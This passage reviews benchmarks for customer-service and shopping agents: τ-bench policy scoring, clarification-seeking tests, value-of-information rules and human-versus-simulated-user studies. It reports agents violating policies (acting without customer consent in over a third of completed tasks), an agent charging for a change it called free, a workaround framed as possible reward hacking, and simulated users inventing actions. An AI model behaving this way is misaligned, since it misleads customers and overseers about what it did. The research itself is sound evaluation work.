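C is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it didn't. V is the number of violations, and the bracketed term is 1 if there were none and 0 otherwise. If Mei's task were scored this way, an agent that returned the bottle without asking would get 1 for completion and 0 for completion under policy, so a shop could see that it had completed the task but violated a policy.

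A third measure, the risk ratio, reports violations by category. A store could use it to distinguish an agent that acts without consent from one that goes beyond its assigned task, even if both had the same overall score.

Levy and colleagues tested three agents. On average, completion under policy was less than two thirds of the completion rate, so the agents broke at least one rule in more than a third of the tasks they completed. These agents are old, and current models may follow rules better, but the results show that a completion rate can include many tasks in which an agent broke a rule.

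This method can only detect violations of rules that the designers wrote down and found a way to check. It also tests employees' tasks, such as updating records, rather than conversations with customers who want refunds. τ-bench could adopt the separate scores without the tasks. Its trajectories already record whether the agent asked for the explicit yes that the policies require.

### Does a failure show that the agent broke a rule?

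An agent can also fail a τ² task while following the policy. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (November 2025) gives an example in which a customer wanted to change the flights on a basic economy booking. The airline doesn't allow this, so the benchmark's expected response was a refusal.

The policy let basic economy customers change cabins, so Claude Opus 4.5 proposed upgrading the ticket first and then changing the flights, which the higher fare allowed. The customer would pay more but could travel on the new date. The checker marked the attempt as a failure because the final database didn't match the one expected after a refusal.

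Anthropic called the solution legitimate, but it had an interest in presenting its own model's failure favourably. It also acknowledged that finding a way around an intended restriction could, in other contexts, count as reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the rules to get a better score). If an airline intended basic economy customers to have no way of changing their flights, it should have written that into the policy, because neither the agent nor the customer could know about an unwritten rule.

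*SABER*, by Cuadron and colleagues at a different company, supports Anthropic's interpretation. One of its corrected airline tasks also involves a basic economy ticket, and they say the applicable rule is to upgrade to economy before changing the flight.

Whether the upgrade helps the customer depends on its price and on whether they agreed to it. Cuadron and colleagues illustrate the risk with a customer who wants to change a $71 ticket, but only if the change is free. The agent makes the change and then tells them it cost $100 more. For the same reason, an agent should explain the cost of an upgrade and wait for an answer before making it. A corrected answer key can list the upgrade as acceptable, but it doesn't record whether the customer agreed to it beforehand.

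### What the maintainers fixed

Sierra accepted many of the criticisms. Many of its corrections in τ³ came from auditors at Amazon, where Cuadron and colleagues work. Sierra also reports that it brought the scoring closer to the policy.

According to Future AGI's *tau bench explained*, a guide from a software vendor, the more than 75 fixes include removing impossible constraints and telling the simulated user what to do when its first choice isn't available. The guide also says that the original 2024 repository now carries a warning that its tasks are out of date. An agent newly tested on the original version may therefore still lose points for following the policy.

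The corrections address wrong answer keys and vague instructions better than gaps in what the checker tests. If Zhang and colleagues did audit the corrected tasks, an agent that does nothing still passes nearly half of the airline tasks. Their audit left out retail, so it is unclear how many of the retail checkers would detect a skipped step.

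## Experiments that withhold details from the agent

Several corrections to τ-bench added details that the customers' instructions had left out by accident. Other researchers remove details on purpose, so that they know in advance what an agent needs to ask. In June 2026, Matsnev removed details from WebShop's requests to create WebShop-Clarification, described in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*.

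Half of the requests in Matsnev's experiment are unchanged from WebShop. Matsnev removed the attributes and options from the other half, keeping only the product type and price limit. For example, a request for waterproof black-and-blue sneakers with soft soles for under $90 would become a request for sneakers under $90.

The agent can search, click or "request clarification". If it asks for clarification of a request with details removed, it receives the full original request and continues shopping.

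### Rating the request separately from the plan

Many agents report how confident they are in each action as a number from 0 to 1. Confidence can be low because the shop has forty similar shirts or because the customer never mentioned a colour. The agent needs to ask a question only in the second case, but a single number doesn't distinguish the two.

Matsnev's method therefore asks for two numbers. Before choosing an action, the agent rates how incomplete the request is. The prompt defines three points on the scale:

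- 0 means that the request settles every choice.
- 0.5 means that at least one choice is open and the customer probably has a preference about it.
- 1 means that critical details are missing.

If the rating is 0.5 or higher, the agent must ask for clarification. It also rates its confidence in the action and keeps both ratings in its record for later steps. The method uses only the prompt, so it works with commercial models whose internal calculations are hidden.

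Matsnev compared this with two simpler prompts that ask only for confidence. One leaves earlier ratings out of the agent's record and the other keeps them in. All three prompts tell the agent that it can request clarification.

### Precision and recall of asking

iPrefBench, described earlier, counts the details that an agent obtains. Matsnev counts tasks, and an agent gets credit for a stripped request if it asks at any point. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that came on stripped requests, counting one question per task. Recall is the share of stripped requests on which it asked.

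Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, 50 of them with details withheld. It asks for clarification on 60 tasks, including 40 of those with details withheld. Its precision is 40/60, or 67%, and its recall is 40/50, or 80%. It also asks unnecessary questions on 20 of the 50 complete requests, or 40%.

Researchers often combine the two measures into F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The table compares this agent with two that never read the request.

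| Agent | Precision | Recall | Complete requests questioned | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent in the example | 67% | 80% | 40% | 0.73 |
| Always asks | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |

An agent that always asks for clarification gets an F1 of 0.67, so a lower score is not evidence that an agent can tell a request with details removed from a complete one.

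Precision also depends on how many requests are incomplete. If only 10 of the 100 customers had left something out, the same agent would ask 8 of them and 36 of the other 90, and its precision would fall to 18%. A shop would need to know how often its own customers leave out details before it could use the 67% figure.

### Results on WebShop-Clarification

The next table compares Matsnev's method with the simplest prompt, under which the agent gives one confidence rating that is left out of the record. The success rate is for shopping tasks, with stripped and complete requests combined.

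| Model | F1, one rating | F1, two ratings | Success, one rating | Success, two ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 11.2% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.12 | 0.61 | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.07 | 0.51 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.17 | 0.25 | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 24.5% | 13.6% |

The second rating raised F1 for all five models, but only GLM-4.7 did better than an agent that always asks. GLM-4.7's precision was 69% and its recall was 83%, close to those of the agent in the worked example.

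Using two ratings instead of one made DeepSeek ask questions much more often when details were missing, but barely reduced its needless questions. Its precision and recall imply that with one rating it asked about 5 of the 50 stripped requests and 31 of the 50 complete ones. With two ratings, it asked about 35 stripped requests and 29 complete ones.

Oddly, DeepSeek first asked far more often when the request was complete. One likely reason is that a request with details removed is easy to satisfy. If the customer wants any sneakers under $90, the agent can just buy a pair. An agent with a long list of requirements may find nothing that meets them all and ask because it is stuck. If so, DeepSeek asked many of its questions because the search was difficult, rather than to check what the customer had left out.

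Some of the "needless" questions may also have been sensible. The original request for black-and-blue sneakers doesn't give a shoe size, but WebShop-Clarification counts it as complete because Matsnev hasn't removed anything from it. The agent's prompt lists size as an example of a missing detail. An agent that asks for the customer's size would lose precision, even though any shoe seller would ask the same question.

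GPT-5.1 had the highest success rate with one rating, although it asked on fewer than 9% of the stripped requests. The second rating hardly changed how often it asked, but its success rate fell by 11 points. Matsnev calls this kind of loss capability dilution. In attempts that failed only with the new method, agents often wrote at length about whether the request was complete and then gave little thought to what to buy.

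The other four models completed more WebShop-Clarification tasks with two ratings. But across all five of Matsnev's benchmarks, the average success rate fell from 28.6% to 27.0%. Matsnev concludes that developers should train models to recognise incomplete requests, and cites work by Suri and colleagues in which training raised a small model's clarification accuracy from 36.5% to 65.2%.

### When a question is worth its cost

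The 0.5 threshold stays the same however serious a mistake would be, although booking a non-refundable flight to the wrong airport can be much more expensive than buying the wrong phone case. Under a decision-theory rule that accounts for this difference, an agent should ask when the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the drawbacks of asking. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the rule to Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966).

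Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the rule to language-model agents. Let θ be what the customer wants, b(θ) the probability the agent gives it, and U(θ, a) the value to that customer of action a. The best the agent can expect without asking is

V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) × U(θ, a)

A question q has several possible answers y. After each one the agent would have new probabilities b_y, so the value of the question is

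VoI(q) = Σ p(y) × V(b_y) − V(b)

The agent asks the question with the largest VoI(q) − c, where c is the penalty for asking, and acts instead if that value is zero or less.

Suppose the agent booking the Chicago flight estimates a 70% chance that the customer wants O'Hare and a 30% chance that they want Midway. Landing at the wrong airport would cost the customer $60 for a taxi. If the agent books O'Hare without asking, the expected loss is 30% of $60, or $18. A reliable answer removes that loss, so the question is worth $18. If the interruption costs the customer the equivalent of $5, the agent should ask.

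If the customer's record shows many trips to O'Hare and the agent is 95% sure, the expected loss is only $3, so it should book. But if a mistake would force the customer to buy a new $400 ticket, the expected loss rises to $20, and the agent should ask. An agent that asks only when it is less than 90% sure would book in both cases, because it ignores whether a mistake would cost the customer a taxi fare or a $400 ticket.

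A question is useful only if an answer could change the booking. For example, if every flight to Midway lands after the customer's meeting, the agent has no reason to ask which airport they prefer, though it may still need to explain its choice.

To use the rule, Dong and colleagues have a language model estimate the probabilities. The model considers several yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, predicts how different customers would answer each, and works out how the answers would change its choice. They tested this on two guessing tasks, on choosing one of three flights for a traveller whose earlier choices the agent had seen, and on WebShop requests with details removed. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty per question.

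The researchers had to choose a penalty for each question and a value for each outcome, but they didn't need to tune a confidence threshold. A travel company could use its refund records to estimate how much money it loses on a wrong ticket. It is harder to estimate how much a question annoys a customer.

The agent's probabilities may be wrong too. Matsnev found that GPT-5.1's stated confidence was consistently higher than its success rate. If the same overconfidence affected the agent's guesses about customers, it might assign O'Hare a probability of 95% when 70% was justified. It would then value the airport question at $3 instead of $18 and fail to ask it.

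Two later papers extend the rule. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares asking the user with acting first and letting the user correct the result, and reports more successful tasks with fewer questions than the alternatives it tested. This would favour putting a likely product in the basket for the customer to check, but asking before booking a ticket that can't be changed. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers a person who divides their attention among several tasks. An agent can save that person's time by searching for a detail itself, and if it does ask, it can keep working while it waits for an answer.

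### Spreading requirements across a conversation

In WebShop-Clarification, the agent never has to decide what to ask, because one action reveals all the withheld details. Other benchmarks withhold each detail separately. *ChatShop* (2024), an early example, has 1,500 tasks and uses WebShop's catalogue. A language model plays the shopper, and the agent has to find out what the shopper wants. A stronger model did not always gather information better, which suggests that asking is partly a separate skill.

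Du and colleagues released EComAgentBench in June 2026. They built it from real Amazon products, mostly electronics. Each task has about ten requirements: six in the query, two in the stored profile and two that the agent can learn only by asking. The agent may take up to 100 steps and ask up to 10 questions.

*ShopSimulator* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a Chinese shop built from products on Taobao, a large online marketplace. The shopper starts with a vague request and gives details only when the agent asks. The benchmark can also give the agent the full request at the start, a customer profile, or both a profile and a conversation.

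*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers travel tasks involving flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars and restaurants. The traveller reveals preferences one at a time and only indirectly, so the agent has to infer them. For example, someone who wants a direct flight might mention a packed schedule.

| Benchmark | Test tasks | Who answers | Measure | Best score | Commonest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
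| WebShop-Clarification | 100 | A fixed reply | F1 for asking | 0.76, GLM-4.7 | Needless and missed questions, about equally |
| EComAgentBench | 662 | A script with trigger words | Tasks with an acceptable product | 57.1%, Claude Opus 4.6 | Wrong product attribute |
| ShopSimulator, conversation only | About 2,800 in all settings | A Qwen3 model | Tasks with every requirement met | 38.3%, Claude 4 Sonnet | Buying too early |
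| UserBench | 471 | GPT-4o | Quality of chosen options, 0 to 1 | 0.329, GPT-4o | Preferences never discovered |

The scores aren't comparable with one another, and the best-scoring models in the last two rows, Claude 4 Sonnet (2025) and GPT-4o (2024), are older. ShopSimulator also has about 25,000 training tasks, and UserBench has 2,651.

### Where the agents lose details

EComAgentBench labels every requirement with its source, so a failed attempt shows whether the agent missed something in the query, the profile or an answer. GPT-5.4 satisfied 88.1% of the requirements in the query, 69.8% of those in the profile and 70.9% of those it had to ask about. All seven models that Du and colleagues tested did best on requirements in the query.

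Nearly every model opened the profile, so the profile failures came mainly from failing to use the details in it. The agents read that a customer wanted a black product and then recommended something else. A benchmark that rewarded agents only for obtaining a detail would miss this error.

Agents also struggled with requirements that were in the query but expressed indirectly. For example, one request describes a micro-USB connector as an older, one-way trapezoidal one. On average, the seven models succeeded on 51.8% of tasks with at most one such requirement and 27.2% of tasks with three or more. Du and colleagues found no such drop as the total number of requirements rose, so interpreting the customer's words was harder than keeping track of a long list.

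Of the requirements agents failed to satisfy, 81.5% were product attributes such as colour or connector type, partly because attributes are the most common type of requirement. Agents had the lowest success rate on requirements they had to check in customer reviews, such as whether a charger works with the phone lying down. Du and colleagues examined 104 failures in which the agent had retrieved some review text, and the text contained the necessary evidence in only 28 of them.

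In ShopSimulator, the agent often bought something when it could have asked a question first. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the errors in Claude 4 Sonnet's failed attempts. Nearly 80% of its errors at the buying step were purchases made without confirming the details or after the shopper had refused. Of its errors in using the profile, 56% involved ignoring part of it and 36% involved reading too much into it, which would include treating a general liking for blue as a strict requirement.

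Most models did worse when they had to ask for details in conversation than when they were given the full request. GPT-5's success rate fell from 40.8% to 29.3%, and that of the smallest model tested, Qwen3-8B, fell from 14.1% to 6.5%. Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 30.3% to 38.3%.

Training greatly improved Qwen3-8B's success rate in conversation, raising it to 35.5%. Wang and colleagues first trained the model to imitate successful attempts by GPT-4.1, then used reinforcement learning with a stricter reward than WebShop's. This reward multiplies the share of attributes that match by the share of options that match, and is zero if the price is too high. In the earlier sneaker example, a red pair that met every other condition scored 0.75 under WebShop's formula, but would score 0 under this one.

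When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning alone, the success rate in conversation was 22.3% with the strict reward and 18.6% with the WebShop-style reward. If a model can earn most of the reward without knowing which colour the customer wants, training does less to teach it to ask.

In UserBench, even Claude 4 Sonnet, the best model at asking questions, obtained only 26% of the traveller's preferences that way. It learned another 8% because the simulated user volunteers a preference after three turns without a useful question. GPT-4o learned less in total but chose slightly better options, so here too obtaining a preference didn't guarantee that the agent would use it.

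### Succeeding without asking

An agent can score high on these benchmarks without discovering the details the researchers withheld. One reason is that a request with details removed can have many acceptable answers. Someone who asks for sneakers under $90 may be happy with any colour, in which case the agent should just pick a good pair. WebShop-Clarification still counts not asking as a fault, because Matsnev treats every removed detail as something the customer cares about.

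Wang and colleagues dealt with this by having annotators write each full request for one target product and check that no similar product met all of the request's conditions. They wanted every purchase to be clearly right or wrong, and the method also ensures that the shopper's answers matter. But it gives the shopper firmer preferences than most people have when buying something like badminton shoes.

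A unique target creates a different problem when the agent already has most of the requirements, because it can identify the product without asking about the rest. In EComAgentBench, Claude Opus 4.6 satisfied 68.6% of the requirements it was supposed to ask about, only slightly fewer than GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 asked questions in every task, while Opus and two other models asked in only 10 to 20% of tasks. Even if Opus satisfied every such requirement in the tasks where it asked questions, most of those it satisfied must have been in tasks where it asked none.

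This happened in one of GPT-5.4's successful attempts. The customer wanted a wireless charger with an average rating of at least 3.5 stars and a USB connection, but the agent could learn those last two requirements only by asking. GPT-5.4 asked five questions and learned about the rating, but not the USB connection. The charger it found from the other details had a USB connection anyway, so the attempt counted as a complete success.

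The score for requirements learned by asking is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent asks. The evidence would be stronger if two customers had the same query and profile but gave different answers. If one needed USB and the other needed a different connection, an agent that didn't ask would fail at least one of them.

Agents can also score on UserBench by guessing. For each part of a trip, the agent chooses from about 18 options, of which three are acceptable. A random choice would be acceptable about 17% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 17.1%. In a second version of the test, the agent could suggest several options and was scored on the best one. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.329 to 0.710, although the share of preferences it learned fell from 27% to 15%. Qian and colleagues attribute such gains to guessing and use the single-choice version as their main test.

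### What one question unlocks

A question that a shop assistant might naturally ask, such as "Do you have any other preferences?", can be enough on one benchmark and useless on another. In WebShop-Clarification, if details have been removed from a task, any request for clarification gets the whole original request in reply. An agent that noticed only a missing colour and asked about it would also be told the size.

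UserBench and EComAgentBench make general questions much less useful. In UserBench, the simulated user responds to such a question by saying it is too vague and asking for a more specific one. Under its instructions, "Do you have any preferences for the car?" counts as too general, although most people renting a car could answer it. EComAgentBench gives a similar stock reply if a question contains none of the trigger words for an undisclosed requirement.

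A trigger word can also reveal a detail the agent didn't ask about. In the charger task, GPT-5.4 asked whether reviews had to mention charging the phone upright or lying down, and the word "reviews" caused the minimum rating to be revealed. Its four earlier questions, about the connector, the colour and the stand, had not revealed any withheld details.

Du and colleagues also tested how often the script fails to answer a good question. Of 651 questions clearly aimed at an undisclosed requirement, only 24 (3.7%) failed to unlock it, so the script blocks fewer sensible questions than its short word lists suggest. The audit didn't cover badly aimed questions that unlock a requirement by luck.

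ShopSimulator helps the agent in a different way, by instructing its shopper to refuse a purchase, and give a simple reason, if the agent hasn't yet learned every detail. An agent that missed a gap in the request can therefore discover it by trying to buy something. This second chance may partly explain why Claude 4 Sonnet did better in conversation than with the full request. By contrast, if an agent forgot to ask the Chicago customer about Midway and chose a flight into O'Hare, the customer would refuse it only if they noticed the airport before the agent paid.

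Matsnev simplified the experiment to isolate whether an agent recognises an incomplete request, and suggests that later tests use naturally ambiguous requests and judge the agent's questions. Du and colleagues chose a script so that they could attribute a missed requirement to the agent. They argue that having a language model match questions to requirements would make the results depend on that model and its version.

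That is a good argument for comparing two agents, since both face the same script, but a weaker one for predicting how either would do with customers. People answer general questions and volunteer details in ways that no list of trigger words covers.

Only some of these benchmarks penalise unnecessary questions. In WebShop-Clarification, such questions lower the agent's precision, but UserBench's standard settings deduct nothing for extra turns, and EComAgentBench limits the number of questions without penalising them. Qian and colleagues rarely saw agents ask too much, and they allow other researchers to add a penalty. Leaving it out probably made little difference for the agents they tested in 2025. But training an agent on the standard settings would not discourage it from asking questions until the 20-turn limit.

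### Preferences fixed before the conversation

All four benchmarks fix the customer's preferences before the agent's first message. UserBench comes closest to simulating a customer who is still making up their mind, because the traveller reveals preferences over several turns, but it draws those preferences from a list of 82 at the start. If the agent asks about something the drawn preferences don't cover, the traveller says they have no preference yet, and they never form one.

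Because the designers know the withheld details, they can score agents without human judges. UserBench specifies that the traveller wants a direct flight, so acceptable and unacceptable flights can be prepared in advance. Du and colleagues go further and fix every requirement in code before a language model writes any of the text, so the model can't accidentally change what counts as correct. They also validate the draft tasks, and 259 of 921 failed, some because the query revealed a requirement meant to be hidden.

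The profiles are also invented, because Wang and colleagues could not use real customers' data for privacy reasons. A language model drafted each profile from an existing request, and people revised it. The profile therefore tends to contain preferences that matter for the purchase. A real order history also contains gifts, mistakes and shoes that children have outgrown, and an agent would have to work out which of these to ignore.

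UserBench gives the agent no credit for changing the customer's mind, as with Mei's choice in τ-bench. If a traveller wants a direct flight and the agent points out that a one-stop flight is $200 cheaper, UserBench still counts the one-stop flight as wrong.

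## Studies that replace the simulated user with people

A τ-bench score measures how well an agent serves a language model playing a customer. In 2026, two teams gave the customer's instructions to people instead, to test whether the score also predicts how well the agent would serve human customers.

### The same tasks with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran all 165 tasks of the original τ-bench with people as the customers. (Xuhui Zhou, the lead author, is not the Zhou who led WebArena.) They recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Each participant read a customer's instruction, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and chatted with an agent running on GPT-5.2. When they thought the task was finished, they ended the chat and filled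 in a survey about how it had gone.

Three separate groups of people each covered all the tasks, which gave 495 conversations and a measure of how much the groups differed. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. Four of the models were specially trained to imitate users or human conversation.

The researchers used GPT-5 to screen the human conversations and kept only those in which the participant had played the role well and answered the survey thoughtfully. One researcher also rated 51 of the conversations. GPT-5 rejected 15 of these, including six that the researcher would have kept. The remaining sample may therefore contain fewer careless or eccentric customers than a real shop would have.

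### Four measures of behaviour and the User-Sim Index

A program searched the customers' messages for words and patterns that fall into four groups:

- Communication style (D1) covers matters such as message length and polite words.
- Information pattern (D2) covers how much the customer reveals, and how early.
- Clarification (D3) covers how often the customer asks questions, challenges the agent, or sounds certain or unsure.
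- Error reaction (D4) covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach.

Each group contains several measurements. If M is a simulated user's value for one of them and H is the value for people, their similarity is

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. The similarity for this measurement is 100 × 2 × 1 / 30, or about 7 out of 100. The D1 score is the average similarity across the style measurements, and the other three scores are calculated the same way.

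The User-Sim Index (USI) combines these four scores with two others:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

- ECE, the expected calibration error, compares the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, take the gap between the two rates at each level, ignore its direction, and average the gaps weighted by the number of tasks.
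- Eval measures how closely the simulated user's survey answers match people's answers about the same conversations.

DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest to people, with a USI of 76.0. It scored 86.6 for information pattern but only 45.1 for style. One group of people scored 92.7 when compared with the others, which is a more realistic ceiling than 100.

More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, well below the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B at 69.5.

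The index is a poor guide for someone who only wants accurate success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an ECE of 0.081, as low as that of the human groups, but its USI of 60.3 put it 28th of the 31 models. This is partly because the index counts habits that may not affect an agent, such as how often the customer uses a dash. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the components separately.

### How people and simulated users write

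The table compares people with GPT-4o, which was also the agent in many of the earlier τ-bench experiments.

| Share of customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite word | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one retail task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the human participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, simulating the customer, gave the same name and zip code in a full sentence and added that it didn't remember the order number. Later it confirmed the item, order and refund method in a single message. GPT-4o finished in three turns, while the person took eight.

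For the last row of the table, the program counts phrases such as "instead" anywhere in the conversation, without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. The comparison therefore shows that GPT-4o changes direction more often, but not that it does so in response to errors.

These differences affect how well a benchmark tests clarification. When a customer types only a name, the agent has to find out the rest, but if the simulated customer supplies most of the details in an orderly way, an agent that is poor at asking questions can still score well.

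### Higher scores on most tasks, lower scores on the hardest

The GPT-5.2 agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people and up to 77.8% of those with simulated users. The 77.8% is the highest rate among the 31 models used to simulate users, so the typical difference is smaller, but the agent still succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. Zhou and colleagues call simulation an "easy mode". The agent succeeded less often with the four specially trained models than with people. The researchers attribute this to those models' trouble following complicated instructions, since they weren't especially realistic in other ways.

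*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, January 2026) found that simulated users make an agent look worse than it is on the hardest tasks, which seems at first to contradict the preceding paragraph.

One study used GPT-4o as the agent and ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer. It grouped the tasks into six levels by number of successful runs, from zero to five, and gave three tasks from each level to participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups. Each person attempted four tasks.

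The agent never succeeded at the hardest tasks with simulated users, but it succeeded in 30.8% of attempts with American participants. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with American participants. In every country, it also succeeded less often with participants aged 18 to 34 than with simulated users on the two easiest difficulty levels.

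In both studies, simulation overstated the average success rate. Seshadri and colleagues chose equal numbers of tasks from each level, so the simulated success rate on their 18 tasks was 50.0%. The rate with American participants was 45.2%, a smaller gap than in the other study.

The mix of tasks probably explains some of the remaining difference. For example, if simulation understates success by 30 points on the hardest tasks and overstates it by 20 on all others, the average will be 15 points too high when a tenth of the tasks are among the hardest, and 5 points too low when half are. The full τ-bench has a smaller share of very hard tasks for GPT-5.2 than the balanced sample had for GPT-4o, so simulation would overstate success on average. Differences in the studies' agents, domains and participants may also contribute.

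Some of the gap on the hardest tasks also comes from sorting tasks by their simulated success rate. A task with no successes in five simulated runs can only stay the same or improve when people replace the simulated user, and a few more simulated runs might have produced a success too. This doesn't explain the 21-point drop on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, where results could have moved either way.

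### Who caused the failures

A lower success rate with people doesn't necessarily mean the agent served them worse. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, matched for difficulty, and judged who was responsible for each failure.

| Cause of failure | With people | With simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 24.5% | 48.9% |
| Customer | 62.2% | 40.0% |
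| Both | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| Other | 2.2% | 8.9% |

Seshadri and colleagues attribute the customers' errors to the ambiguity, misunderstandings and partial compliance that are natural in human conversation. A good agent should be able to handle much of this by asking another question, as with Yusuf's thermostat.

But some of the errors probably came from role-playing. In one task, the participant is told that they regret buying a 500 ml water bottle and want a 1,000 ml one like another they recently ordered. If that exact bottle has sold out, they will accept a different material. A participant may forget this last condition, whereas a real customer would know which materials they would accept. The success rates with people may therefore be lower than an agent would achieve with real customers making the same requests, and simulated users may seem like "easy mode" partly because role-playing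 participants are unusually hard to serve.

### Dialect, country and the choice of model

Simulated users matched some groups of people better than others. The American participants in the study by Seshadri and colleagues were either White people who mostly spoke Standard American English or Black people who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with the first group and 39.4% of those with the second. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

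The calibration error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American English. For the second group, the agent also more often took the right action but got a detail wrong, such as the item number. The gap in success was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although the 33.4% comes from only 22 participants.

Among participants aged 18 to 34, the calibration error was 18.9 points for both Indian participants and speakers of African American English, compared with 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English. Simulation therefore predicted success on individual tasks poorly for Indian participants, but this does not mean the agent served them worse overall. The agent succeeded in 46.2% of conversations with Indian participants, and success rates did not differ significantly between countries.

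Race and dialect were correlated in the American sample, so the study can't separate the effect of wording from other differences between the groups. Either explanation would give a shop reason to test the agent with the customers the shop expects to serve. The average benchmark score would not show an 11-point difference in how often two groups get what they asked for.

The agent's success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks and changed only the customer model. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each figure varied by more than three points between runs, so some of the nine-point range may be due to chance. Still, a company that changes its simulated user could mistake a higher success rate for an improvement in its agent.

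### When the reward and the customer disagree

After each conversation, participants in the larger study said whether the agent had completed their task. Their answers had little connection with τ-bench's reward. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that earned a reward of 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that earned a reward of 1.

People were therefore slightly more likely to call a failed attempt successful than a passed one. Refusals probably explain this. One survey answer covered cases in which a policy kept the agent from completing the task and the agent clearly explained why, and 81% of the conversations given that answer had earned full reward. When an airline agent correctly refuses to change a ticket, the customer can accurately report that the ticket wasn't changed, even though the agent deserves the 1 it gets from the program.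 If the 33% includes these refusals, much of it doesn't reflect disagreement about what happened.

The 70.6% is harder to explain. A participant could be satisfied with an attempt that the program failed for several reasons:

- They may not know the policy. A customer who gets a refund on a non-refundable ticket has every reason to be pleased, although the agent broke a rule.
- They may not know the correct outcome. If the agent picks the second-cheapest lamp and calls it the cheapest, the customer would have to search the catalogue to find out.
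- They may have departed from their instruction, for example by agreeing to an exchange that their character didn't want. The agent did what they asked, but the database doesn't match the answer key.
- The answer key may be wrong. The study used the original tasks, before the corrections described earlier.

Yao and colleagues anticipated part of this problem in the τ-bench paper, where they note that human evaluation would need customers to judge whether the agent had resolved the request and experts to judge whether it had followed the rules. The participants could judge only whether their request had been resolved. The survey instructions were to think about whether they had achieved their goal, with no request to judge whether the agent had followed the rules.

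The results are good evidence that the reward does not measure customer satisfaction, but weak evidence that it gives the wrong result on whether agents followed the rules. Experts could check the failed attempts that people liked against the policy to see which ones broke a rule and which ones failed because the answer key was wrong. Until that is done, 70.6% is not an estimate of how often τ-bench marks a good attempt as a failure.

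The participants also rated the agent's efficiency, the effort of answering its questions, and whether they would use it again, among other things. Their ratings were almost the same whether the reward was 0 or 1. An agent can be pleasant and quick but choose the wrong product, so a shop would need to measure both reward and user ratings.

When a language model fills in the survey, its ratings differ from people's. GPT-5.1's ratings of how human-like the agents were exceeded people's by 55% of the length of the scale, and its overall scores were higher by 18% of the scale. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

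### Simulated users that leak or invent details

A simulated user can also fail by breaking its own instructions. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) checked for this in 375 tasks from the current τ-bench domains, including 50 airline and 114 retail tasks. GPT-5.5 was always the agent, and seven models played the customer in turn.

For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 used the customer's instructions to write a list of requirements for the simulated user. These might include waiting for the agent to ask before giving an order number, or not inventing information. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the lists, and Opus then graded the conversations. The User Fidelity Score is the share of conversations in which the simulated user met every requirement.

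The table shows five of the seven models.

| Simulated user | Airline: agent's success | Airline: fidelity | Retail: agent's success | Retail: fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88.0% | 94.0% | 88.6% | 92.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0% | 84.0% | 85.1% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 92.0% | 68.0% | 86.0% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.0% | 74.0% | 71.9% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.0% | 58.0% | 58.8% | 71.7% |

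GPT-5.5 had its highest airline score with Qwen3.6-35B as the customer, even though Qwen broke its instructions in almost a third of those conversations. Averaged over all four domains, GPT-5.5's score varied by 15.2 points depending on who played the customer.

The simulated user's most common fault was revealing information too early, which the graders recorded 480 times. One simulated customer in the telecom domain opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002." On average, these early disclosures changed the agent's success rate by only about four points, and not always in the same direction. The simulated user abandoned or changed its goal only 134 times, but this lowered the success rate by about 52 points.

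Jain and Sandhu also give examples of invented facts. In a telecom task, Gemma-26B reported that it was switching off airplane mode but never did. In another, it reported that a picture message had gone through, although the last check had shown a failure.

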